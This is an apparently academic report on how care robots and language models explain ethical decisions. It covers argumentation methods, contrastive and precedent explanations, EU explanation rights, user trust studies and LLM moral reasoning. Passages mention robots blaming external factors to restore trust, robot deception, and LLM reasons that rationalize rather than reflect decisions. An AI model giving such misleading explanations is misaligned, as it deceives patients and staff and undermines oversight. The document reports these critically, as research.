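Each action has an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. If one action is preferable to another under a clause of the principle, the clause and the preferable action's scores form a further argument, which attacks the assumption that the other action's consequences are acceptable. Warning defeats the other three actions in this way, and no argument attacks it, so the software reports that warning is justified. If two actions are each preferable to the other under different clauses, their arguments attack each other, and the software reports that the robot could defend either.

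The attacks also explain why the robot rejected an action. Liao and colleagues explain the decision not to charge the battery by saying that one step of harm prevention, even with the loss of one step of autonomy, is preferable to one step of readiness. They leave out benefit because both actions score −1 on it. But they also leave out that charging scores −1 on harm prevention, so their explanation understates the case against charging.

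The software normally constructs arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, on the assumption that other actions are less preferable. This shortcut would give the wrong result for the refused dose. Notifying scores 0, 0 and −1, so the software would construct no argument for it. Accepting the refusal scores +1 on autonomy, and the argument for accepting it would be unopposed. The software would therefore justify accepting the refusal, although the two-clause principle favours notifying and the robot did notify.

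Liao and colleagues prove that the surviving actions are exactly those the principle can rank first, but they assume that each such action has an argument. Constructing an argument for every action would solve the problem. The Andersons' scoring also avoids the problem in this case because it gives notifying a +1 for preventing harm.

The robot can also use arguments to explain its view of the facts. Suppose its sensors report that the battery is both fully charged and low. The robot would normally infer from a full charge that the battery isn't low, but this inference assumes the battery is working properly. If another sensor reports a fault, the inference fails and the robot concludes that the battery is low. On a ward, a similar method could explain why the robot took a shake of the head for a refusal. A supervisor may care more about this explanation than about the ranking of the duties.

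Liao and colleagues do not link a clause to the cases that produced it, and they leave this for future work. Without that link, the robot can report that harm prevention outweighed autonomy, but it cannot report whose judgement that was.

### Why notify and not accept?

People who ask for an explanation often have a particular alternative in mind. The patient wants to know why the robot notified the supervisor instead of accepting her refusal. A program can compute a contrastive explanation by making small changes to the facts and checking which ones would have led to that alternative. Lindner and Möllney point out that necessary reasons are a basis for such explanations, because they show what would have had to be different.

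The search is short for a robot that decides by the two precedents. We can start from the refused dose and make notifying one step less attractive on each duty in turn.

| Change | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | −2 | Notify |
| Less harm to prevent | 0 | +1 | −2 | Accept |
| Less benefit to gain | +1 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Greater loss of autonomy | +1 | +1 | −3 | Neither precedent binds |

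Only the change in harm leads the robot to accept the refusal, because it makes the case identical to the precedent in which the experts accepted. The robot can therefore explain that it notified because the refusal risked harm, and that without this risk it would have accepted, as the experts did in an earlier case. It can leave out benefit, because losing that step would not have changed its decision.

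The actions the robot must compare depend on the question. If the patient asks why it didn't warn her first, it needs scores for warning. In the eldercare example, warning is better than notifying on autonomy and equal on everything else, so a robot that had notified without warning her first would have no good answer.

Researchers have used the same idea for other kinds of software. Lindner and Möllney describe a method by Russell that finds the smallest change to a program's input that would have changed its output. They also describe a system by Borgo and colleagues that compares a computer's plan with an alternative proposed by the user, for instance by showing that the user's plan costs more.

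The term "most similar" needs care in ethics. A robot might have accepted if there had been either one step less harm or two steps more loss of autonomy. Calling the first change smaller assumes that steps on different duties are the same size, so it is safer to report both changes.

### Citing a precedent

A robot that decides by precedents can also explain a decision by citing the precedent that determined it. For the refused dose, it can say that experts chose to notify in an earlier case with the same risk, the same loss of autonomy and less benefit. If someone objects that the experts accepted a refusal in another case, the robot can reply that that case involved no risk of harm.

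Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, turned exchanges like this into a formal method for explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems. The examples from which the system learned serve as precedents. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, refined the method, which works like an argument between two lawyers:

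1. The defender of the decision cites a past case with the same outcome.
2. The opponent points to features that make the new case weaker than the precedent, or cites a past case with the opposite outcome.
3. The defender replies that other features of the new case compensate for the weakness.

An explanation is a strategy for defending the decision that works whatever the opponent does. If the *a fortiori* test binds the new case, the opponent cannot point to any weaker features in that case.

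The program still has to choose which precedent to cite. In three datasets, an average of 82, 76 and 106 cases per decision qualified as the best precedent under Prakken and Ratsma's definition. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead looked for the precedent with the fewest features on which the new case was weaker, and broke ties by the number of identical features. This reduced the averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6, though they call their definition "somewhat ad-hoc".

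Someone also has to decide which features can compensate for which. Van Woerkom and colleagues give an example about the risk that a convict will reoffend. A past judgement rated a 45-year-old with four earlier offences as high risk. A 50-year-old with five earlier offences is older, which lowers the risk, but the extra offence may compensate for that. If the man in the precedent had been 20, one extra offence might not compensate for the larger age difference.

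Prakken and Ratsma allowed every compensation in their experiments. Under that setting, the robot could defend either notifying or accepting in the open case (+1, −1, −2), which neither precedent settles. It could cite the case in which the experts notified and claim that the harm prevented compensates for the lost benefit, or cite the case in which they accepted and claim that the lost benefit compensates for the added risk. Because the method can defend both decisions, it doesn't explain why the robot made one rather than the other.

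Explanations can be shorter when precedents include a stated reason, as they do in Horty's model, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) builds on. If the experts had written that the harm alone was enough, the robot could cite that remark and leave out the rest of the profile.

If precedents conflict, the robot should cite both, because citing only one would be misleading. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent favours the plaintiff in a new case and another favours the defendant.

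*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a system that cites the legal source of each rule it applies. A ward robot could similarly cite a paragraph of the hospital's medication policy. The developers avoided precedents because these would have required an extensive database, and because case law can differ between institutions and often has no single authoritative wording. When the rules don't settle a case, the decision-support system looks for missing information that would settle it, which is more useful than reporting that it has no answer.

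### How the methods compare

The methods give noticeably different explanations of the same notification, and the reader needs different knowledge to follow them.

| Method | What the robot would report | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every score, difference and comparison | The notation and the logic |
| Sufficient reason | Missing the dose risked harm and it could not wait | The ward's rule |
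| Attacking arguments | Preventing harm outweighed the loss of autonomy | The duties and the size of a step |
| Contrast | Without the risk of harm, it would have accepted | Very little |
| Precedent | Experts notified in a case with the same risk and less benefit | The earlier case and who judged it |

A contrastive explanation is the shortest that still helps, but it covers only one alternative. The reader learns more about what the robot will do next time from a sufficient reason, since the robot will notify whenever the same facts hold. But someone who doesn't know the underlying rule may not see why those facts matter. Lindner and Möllney note, for example, that a listener who has never heard of the no-harm principle may ask why causing a death counts against an action. They suggest that a dialogue might help, and had begun a user study to find out which reasons suit which purpose.

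The first four methods give faithful explanations if they use the same scores and the same formula or principle that produced the decision. A precedent is a faithful explanation only if the robot decides by precedents. Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification of a machine-learned decision can easily become a rationalization if it doesn't reflect the system's real reasons. This can happen even with the two-clause principle, which came from the precedents. In the open case, the robot notifies because of the clause on harm. If it cited the precedent instead, the staff might think that experts had already settled such cases.

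### Accurate explanations that mislead or fail

An explanation can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the patient in the ward rule is confused and also needs the dose now. The robot then has two sufficient reasons, *r* ∧ *c* and *r* ∧ *n*, which share only the risk of harm. If the robot mentions only the risk and the confusion, the supervisor may wrongly conclude that it would have accepted a lucid patient's refusal.

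Sometimes a verdict has several sufficient reasons with no fact in common. Lindner and Möllney describe a lever that kills two people when pulled. Each death is enough to make pulling it impermissible, so no single fact is necessary for the verdict. The necessary reasons are four "or" statements, for example that pulling the lever causes the first death or the second. None of these statements is part of a sufficient reason, so HERA's shortest type of explanation doesn't exist for this case. A contrastive search that changed one fact at a time would also find no explanation. The robot has to give both reasons and say that either would have been enough.

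An explanation can also rest on a number that nobody can justify. The Delft hospital robot could truthfully cite the weights that kept it to one side of the corridor, but if a nurse asked why it used those weights, the only answer would be that they came from earlier software. The scores and bounds in the eldercare robot's explanations need justification too. Explanations that cite precedents are better in this respect, because the nurse can find out who made the earlier decision and argue with them.

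A faithful explanation does not justify a decision that came from a bad rule. If the robot reports a harmless refusal and cites a precedent that a nurse recorded by mistake, the explanation is accurate, but the precedent is a poor reason to report. A more persuasive answer about patient safety would have hidden the mistake.

A harmless rule can also give the wrong kind of reason. Lindner and Möllney borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "I visit you because visiting is not bad" would be a correct explanation under HERA's deontological principle, but the friend would expect to hear that the visitor cares about him.

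### Building ethics and explanation together

The methods described so far mostly add an explanation to an existing way of deciding. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) proposed that the robot decide by weighing arguments, so that making the decision would also produce the explanation.

Their example is a hospital robot that serves three patients and has to recharge its battery. A patient's request does not reveal how urgent it is, because patients might otherwise mark every request as urgent. The robot knows only how likely it is that the patient wants, say, a glass of water or needs resuscitation. It decides in three steps:

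1. For each possible situation and each moral principle that applies to it, the robot constructs an argument that the principle permits certain actions.
2. For each action, it adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments. An argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the relevance of the principle, a number that is higher for higher-ranking principles.
3. It adds the action's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary goals and performs the action with the highest total.

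Suppose the battery is low and there is a 10% chance that a request is for resuscitation. One principle, with a relevance of 10, permits only answering when the request is urgent. Another, with a relevance of 2, permits only recharging when the request is minor and the battery wouldn't last. The moral support for answering is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the support for recharging is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If both actions are equally useful, the robot recharges. If the first principle had a relevance of 20, the support for answering would be 2, and the robot would answer.

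The arguments record all this, but the patient's life may depend on whether somebody chose 10 or 20. Baum and colleagues require only that the numbers follow the ranking of the principles. They acknowledge that such a robot is not guaranteed to attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope. In their view, its behaviour is always "justifiable", even if nobody can verify that it is ethical. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons, they would let moral rules override usefulness completely.

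"Justifiable" is too favorable a word for this, because the third step allows usefulness to outweigh moral reasons. For example, an action that scores 3 for moral support and 18 for usefulness beats one that scores 10 on both, by 21 to 20.

Producing an explanation also takes work beyond making the decision. If three waiting requests could each be for any of ten tasks, there are 1,000 possible situations, and each needs an argument for every principle that applies. Someone still has to select the few arguments that matter, as with the printout. Baum and colleagues left open how to extract a useful explanation from the arguments. For a robot whose decision software is opaque, they also considered reconstructing the arguments after the decision, but warned that the result might not reflect the robot's true reasons.

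Baum's later work separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, including Baum, 2026) argues that combining the two in a single procedure makes decisions opaque and hard to contest. In GRACE, a moral module uses default rules with priorities to work out which types of action are permissible. A separate module, which may be a language model, chooses the most useful permissible action, and a guard blocks any that are impermissible. A human adviser corrects the rules by giving reasons in individual cases, like the "moral judge" in the reinforcement-learning design described earlier.

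Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined AI therapist. A patient writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. The only rule that applies protects private data such as her location, so the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds this rule and ranks it above privacy. When the therapist later reports such a risk, it can give a reason that a person stated and does not have to justify any weights.

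Suppose the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm now conflicts with a rule about following patients' wishes, and nobody has ranked one above the other. This conflict is much like the one over the refused dose. The moral module permits both actions and leaves the choice to the other module, which may use a neural network to estimate the danger. The moral module can show why both actions were permissible but not why the therapist chose to report her, which is what the patient would most want explained. An adviser could rank the two rules, but would have to do so before the therapist encountered the case.

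Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models. They are developing a full open-source version and have not yet tested how good its justifications are.

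## Why explanations are demanded and what they achieve with people

When the care robot notifies the supervisor about the refused dose, several people may want to know why. The patient may want to object, and a nurse may want to correct the robot's rule. If the patient comes to harm, the hospital will have to establish who was at fault. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. Experiments have mostly measured whether people understand an explanation, like it, or trust the robot more after reading it, rather than whether it serves any of these purposes.

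### Do ethical decisions need reasons?

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that an ethical decision by its nature requires reasons that the agent can give. In their view, a robot's actions must both conform to ethical norms and result from a process that morally obligates the robot to perform them. A robot that reported refusals at random and happened to pick the dangerous ones would therefore not have decided ethically.

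Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, distinguishes three kinds of agency. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley's example is a driver who runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic laws.

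Langley hypothesizes that a system with explainable and normative agency needs no extra mechanism for justified agency, because designers can encode norms much as they encode goals. The two-clause principle learned from the precedents suggests how this could fail, because the principle gives the robot no reason for putting harm before autonomy. Langley treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim and proposes adding each ability to an agent separately, then testing the combination.

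One objection is that humans often cannot explain their own moral judgements. Psychologists call it "moral dumbfounding" when people stick to a verdict after running out of reasons for it. The people interviewed about kidneys and the engineers in Delft had similar trouble putting their reasons into words. We don't usually conclude that such people can't make ethical decisions.

Langley accepts that people's reports on their own decisions are rarely perfect but still considers them useful. Langley holds machines to a stricter standard and rejects plausible rationalisations made after the event. This standard rules out opaque decision procedures learned from large training sets.

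This double standard has practical grounds. A rule-based robot can easily record its reasons, while a nurse cannot inspect her own brain. Her colleagues also know her well enough to predict much of what she will do, and her mistakes affect only one ward, whereas a faulty rule may run in every robot the company sells. But these grounds concern safety and control, and they don't show that a decision is unethical just because nobody can state the reasons for it. The case for explanations therefore has to rest mainly on what people can do with them.

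### Contesting a decision

The patient can object effectively only if she knows what the decision was based on. Suppose the robot scored the missed dose as harmful because its records still list a drug that her doctor stopped yesterday. She can point out the mistake if the explanation names the drug, but not if the robot tells her only that it acted for her safety. Farooq and Iqbal (2025) similarly argue in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* that people need to understand how a robot makes decisions about them before they can properly consent to dealing with it.

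A hospital might reply that it owes her a justification, which it can give without knowing how the robot works. If missing the dose was dangerous and hospital policy requires that staff be told, those facts answer her complaint however the robot reached its decision. This reply seems right if she objects to the outcome. It is less convincing if she suspects that the robot reports elderly patients more readily than young ones, because the hospital could justify each report separately and still miss a pattern that a faithful explanation might expose.

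The explanation also comes too late to undo this decision, because the supervisor already knows about the refusal. If the robot had first warned the patient and given its reason, she could have objected in time.

Farooq and Iqbal would make a right to explanation depend on how seriously the decision affects people, how complex and urgent it is, whether an explanation would compromise privacy or security, and whether an understandable one is technically feasible. Urgency and privacy are sensible limits, but complexity is more doubtful because it would exempt the systems whose decisions are hardest to contest.

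### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

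The duty to explain such decisions comes from Article 15(1)(h); Article 22 itself does not mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice interpreted on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result.

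According to the court, a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, but it might by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to disclose.

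In this report's terms, the court required a faithful explanation, rejected a full trace and looked favourably on a contrastive one. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover the care robot. The hospital could argue that the decision is not solely automated, because the supervisor decides what happens after the notification. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a robot whose recommendations the staff nearly always follow.

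Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

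Article 86 would probably not cover an ordinary care robot, because Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not everyday nursing care. A robot that counts as a medical device can be high-risk under a different part of the Act, but Article 86 does not apply to that part.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its own starting date of 2 August 2026 appears unchanged. But the right applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the postponed chapter. On the most natural reading, people will get little practical use from Article 86 before December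 2027.

### Correcting the agent

Nurses can correct a rule more easily when they see it applied. A nurse might approve the rule "report any risk of harm" in a workshop, but she will notice the problem at once when she reads that the robot called the supervisor because a missed vitamin tablet counts as harm. Farooq and Iqbal likewise argue that transparency helps developers find biases and errors.

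Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built an agent whose explanations could be useful in this way. It schedules nurses under 20 policies, most of which record individual nurses' preferences. A schedule gets 3 penalty points for each preference it breaks and, for each understaffed shift, 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. When a user asks why the agent gave a nurse a certain day off, the software forbids that choice, reschedules and reports which policies the new schedule violates. A manager who knows that one of those policies is out of date can then remove it.

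The people who know which refusals matter are on the ward and don't read logs, so they need explanations in ordinary language. Developers may be able to do without these explanations because they have logs and test cases.

A more serious limitation is that explanations help only when something prompts people to ask for one. If the robot wrongly accepts a dangerous refusal, it sends no message, and the staff may not learn that there was a decision to question. So someone also has to review a sample of the cases in which the robot did nothing.

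### Assigning responsibility after harm

Alaieri and Vellino connect explanation with responsibility. If designers wrote the robot's rules, they think the designers are responsible for those rules, along with any owners who knew about them. If the robot learned its rules from experience, they think the machine bears more of the responsibility. They also report the opposing view that people must always answer for what their robots do, and the argument that nobody can be held responsible for an agent whose decisions nobody can fully predict. They add that this is especially true if nobody can fully explain its actions.

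Using this as a basis for liability would reward manufacturers for building robots they cannot explain. It seems better to hold the manufacturer or the hospital liable whether or not they can explain the decision. An explanation would still help locate the fault. The pharmacy database might have omitted a drug, a nurse might have recorded a bad precedent, or the company might have set the wrong bound.

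There is a little evidence that explanations help people assign accountability. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving vehicles. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why" questions, but participants who received them were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or a near miss.

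### Trusting as far as is warranted

Alaieri and Vellino think people will come to trust robots through repeated good experiences and through decisions that are predictable and can be explained afterwards. In their example, a robot finds the best solution to a complicated moral problem, but people who can't follow the calculation may wrongly conclude that it acted unethically. A clear explanation could correct this. They add that such explanations might impress people and eventually convince them that robots make better ethical decisions than humans.

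That last step should concern hospitals, because an impressive explanation can also accompany a wrong decision. Farooq and Iqbal warn that simplifying a complex system can lead to misplaced confidence. People need to trust the robot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, rather than simply trust it more.

Suppose 80 of the robot's 100 refusals are right. One supervisor approves 90% of both the right and the wrong refusals, so she approves 18 of the 20 wrong ones. A second supervisor approves 85% of the right refusals and 30% of the wrong ones, so she approves only six wrong ones. Because the second supervisor approves 74 refusals in total and the first approves 90, the second would probably score as less trusting on a questionnaire, although her trust is better placed.

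### Can people predict the robot after an explanation?

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could use an explanation to predict a robot's judgement in a new case. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding those who took less than three minutes or more than 30.

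Each participant read the trolley problem, the robot's judgement on it and an explanation based on a utilitarian principle, a deontological one or a principle of doing no harm. The explanation either covered only pulling the lever or also contrasted this with refraining, which made six groups of about 40 people. Participants then read the footbridge dilemma and rated how likely the robot was to judge pushing the man ethical, refraining ethical, both ethical or neither ethical.

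People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than the other groups did. The most informative comparison is between the utilitarian and deontological groups that received the shorter explanation, because both had read the same verdict, that the man could pull the lever. The utilitarian group read that the reason was that five saved lives are better than one, while the deontological group read that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Their predictions about the footbridge differed significantly, so participants must have used the reason as well as the verdict.

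They didn't always use it correctly. The robot's deontological principle permits refraining on the footbridge because doing nothing is not inherently bad. The contrastive explanation for the trolley case included this point, yet the group that read it rated "neither is ethical" significantly higher than the corresponding utilitarian group did.

Contrastive explanations had no statistically significant advantage over the shorter ones. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the contrast themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information. They tested simple principles on one pair of closely related dilemmas. They expect that principles with several conditions, such as double effect, may need more explanation. A ward robot's principle could be even harder to infer, because it also depends on how somebody scored the patient's situation.

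### Do people understand and prefer the explanations?

Merhout and Inclezan showed 12 people two explanations from their scheduling agent. The first explained why a nurse had a particular Saturday off, and the second why another nurse was not on the day shift on a particular Thursday. For each explanation, nine people said it made sense without rereading. Three thought the first contained too little information, and five thought the same of the second.

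According to the explanation about Howard, every possible schedule would have violated a policy if he had worked that shift. The explanation gave the example of a colleague who would have lost her preferred shift. But the program had stopped searching after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, so it had not shown that every schedule would violate a policy. A note at the end said that other schedules might violate different policies, but didn't mention that there might be a schedule that violated none. Ten of the 12 participants still rated their understanding of the explanation at 4 or 5 out of 5. People can find an explanation clear without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

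Winikoff ran a larger experiment on BDI agents, the type of program in the unmanned-aircraft prototype. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three scenarios each. They received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Of 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check and 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 for the analysis. The median trust scores, out of 5, were:

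| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

Another passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but the groups rank in the same order either way. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given no explanation.

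Winikoff suspects that explanations lower trust when they are too long or complex. Kaptein and colleagues, whom Winikoff cites, also found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation. They speculated that the explanations told people things they already knew.

Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios, preferred full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation gave the reason it had not thrown the pancake instead, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants had probably never wondered about throwing it. A ward robot should therefore find out which alternative the supervisor has in mind before it answers.

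The two types of explanation didn't differ significantly in perceived quality or in whether people thought the level of detail was right. Contrastive explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding in only one of six scenarios, with a *p*-value of 0.041. If the six tests were independent and the explanations made no difference, there would be a 26% chance of at least one result below the 0.05 threshold.

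None of the scenarios was an ethical dilemma. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so the higher trust was appropriate, but the experiment can't show whether an explanation would have helped people notice a mistake.

Explanations may matter more for moral trust than predictability does. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that making a robot's behaviour more explainable affected both trust in its performance and moral trust in it. Making its behaviour more predictable significantly affected only trust in its performance.

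### Justifying a broken norm

When norms conflict, a robot has to break one of them, and somebody will probably disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) compares two responses the robot can give. A mere explanation tells people why it acted. A justification, in the paper's sense, also states which norms and values the action upheld. The care robot could explain that it called the supervisor because the patient had not taken her dose, or justify the call by adding that staff have a duty to protect patients from serious harm.

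In three experiments with a total of 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still consider it generally able to make trustworthy decisions.

This is good evidence that people respond to moral reasons from a robot. It is weaker evidence for the argument from warranted trust, because a patient can't tell from a justification whether it is also a faithful explanation. To meet Langley's standard, the norm in the justification must also have guided the robot's decision.

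Banks and Koban (2021) report less encouraging results in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, which studied whether it matters how a robot frames its reasons. They identified five frames, such as doing what is good, what is logical or what is normal. The frame had no significant effect on people's moral judgements or trust when they watched the robot on video. People who were in the room with the robot held it less responsible if it appealed to what is normal, but only for behaviour related to liberty and oppression. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Phillips and Malle, who compared justifications with mere explanations, not different frames.

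*When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews attempts to repair trust after a robot has let people down. Esterwood and Robert tested several strategies after repeated trust violations, and none fully restored trust. In a navigation task, Bai and Chen found that trust recovered most when the explanation attributed the failure to external factors and least when it attributed the failure to a lack of integrity. A company that designed explanations purely to restore trust would therefore have its robots blame external factors whenever possible, even when those factors were not the cause.

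Some conduct is also hard to justify. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports a study of people's responses to several kinds of deception by robots. When a robot hid something about its own capabilities, participants offered the smallest proportion of justifications and most often said that someone other than the robot was also involved.

### Matching the measurements to the arguments

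Most of these experiments tested how people reacted to an explanation, but the arguments for requiring explanations mostly depend on what people can do with them.

| Argument | What a test would have to measure | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical decisions need reasons | Whether the stated reason produced the decision | None from user studies, because this requires inspecting the software |
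| People must be able to contest decisions | Whether they find real mistakes and get them reversed | Self-rated understanding (Merhout and Inclezan) |
| Experts must be able to correct rules | Whether they find and repair a faulty rule | Predictions about a new dilemma (Krarup and colleagues) |
| Somebody must answer for harm | Whether people identify who was at fault | Accountability for driving incidents (Omeiza and colleagues) |
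| Trust should be warranted | Whether people approve right decisions and reject wrong ones | The overall level of trust (Winikoff; Phillips and Malle) |

Of these, predicting the robot's decisions is the closest to a useful skill, because a nurse who foresees a bad decision can ask for the rule to be changed beforehand. Self-rated understanding is the furthest from a useful skill, because people gave high ratings to an explanation whose main claim the program had not established.

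A more direct test would use decisions that contain known mistakes. Researchers could show nurses a series of refusals in which the robot sometimes relied on an outdated drug record or a faulty rule. Some nurses would see only the decision, some would also see a faithful contrastive explanation, and some would see a reassuring sentence about patient safety. The researchers would count how many mistakes each group found and how many wrong decisions it approved. The two-clause principle would be suitable to test because it leaves out benefit.

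## Language models that give ethical reasons

A large language model can start from the patient's own words, whereas the rule-based and case-based robots need somebody to turn her refusal into facts or scores first. Suppose she says, "Not the white one, it made me dizzy last time." Neither the refused-dose table nor the precedents have an entry for dizziness, but a language model can recognise a possible side effect and suggest telling the doctor. It can also state its reason in fluent English. However, the model generates both the decision and the reason as text, and the reason may not describe what produced the decision.

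### How a language model arrives at a decision

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Four things influence what it writes about the refused dose:

1. In general training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text, which includes nursing manuals, court judgments and arguments about right and wrong.
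2. In further training, people rate the model's answers, or another model rates them against written principles, and the developers adjust the model towards answers with high ratings.
3. The hospital adds instructions for the task, for example to respect patients' decisions but report serious risks.
4. Many models write reasoning text before they answer. Each new word depends on the earlier ones, so this text can change the answer.

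Instructions can greatly change a model's reasoning text. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, told four models to name the people affected, predict the consequences and state what was uncertain before choosing an action. Across 100 dilemmas, the share of reasoning texts that named at most one affected party fell from as much as 31% to under 1%. The share that mentioned no uncertainty fell from as much as 72% to between 1% and 24%, depending on the model. In the case of the refused dose, such an instruction might lead the model to write that it doesn't know whether the patient is confused. These figures measure only the text, and a model can still make a bad decision after writing a fuller one.

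None of the four influences gives a designer a ready-made weight for autonomy. Researchers can estimate weights from a model's choices, as they do from nurses' choices, but averages are just as misleading for models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports a test of five models in which each model's choices were averaged over six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. Four of the five seemed to rank moral principles consistently and in nearly the same order, but this apparent ranking was an artifact of the averaging. Adding up scores doesn't fully describe the models' judgements either. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports that ten models mostly judge a person as a whole by adding up scores for the person's good and bad acts, but in one example all ten preferred the person with the lower total.

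### Mature language and actual choices

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' reasoning on more than 600 trolley problems by ethical theory. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the reasons models give match their choices.

They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at Stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest, those at Stages 3 and 4 from social expectations and rules, and those at Stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles. "I notified the supervisor because hospital policy requires it" would be roughly Stage 4, and "I accepted because every person has a right to decide about her own body" would be Stage 5 or 6.

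Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas: the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food, a broken promise, and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his wife. They posed each dilemma in three versions: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Each model answered each version three times, and other language models assigned every response to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

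| Stage | Models' responses | Typical human adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00. Larger models scored slightly higher, and the wording of the question made no significant difference. The average also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. The researchers called this "moral decoupling" and found it mainly in mid-sized models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout. They hypothesize that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

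The finding about language is fairly convincing, although the published figures do not all agree. In the breakdown by model, only two of the 13 models have any Stage 4 responses, at about 11% each. That would be less than 2% overall, not the reported 10%. The three judge models gave similar average stages but may have disagreed about individual responses, and the researchers recommend checking the results against human ratings. They also acknowledge that the result may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the answers that developers reward in training.

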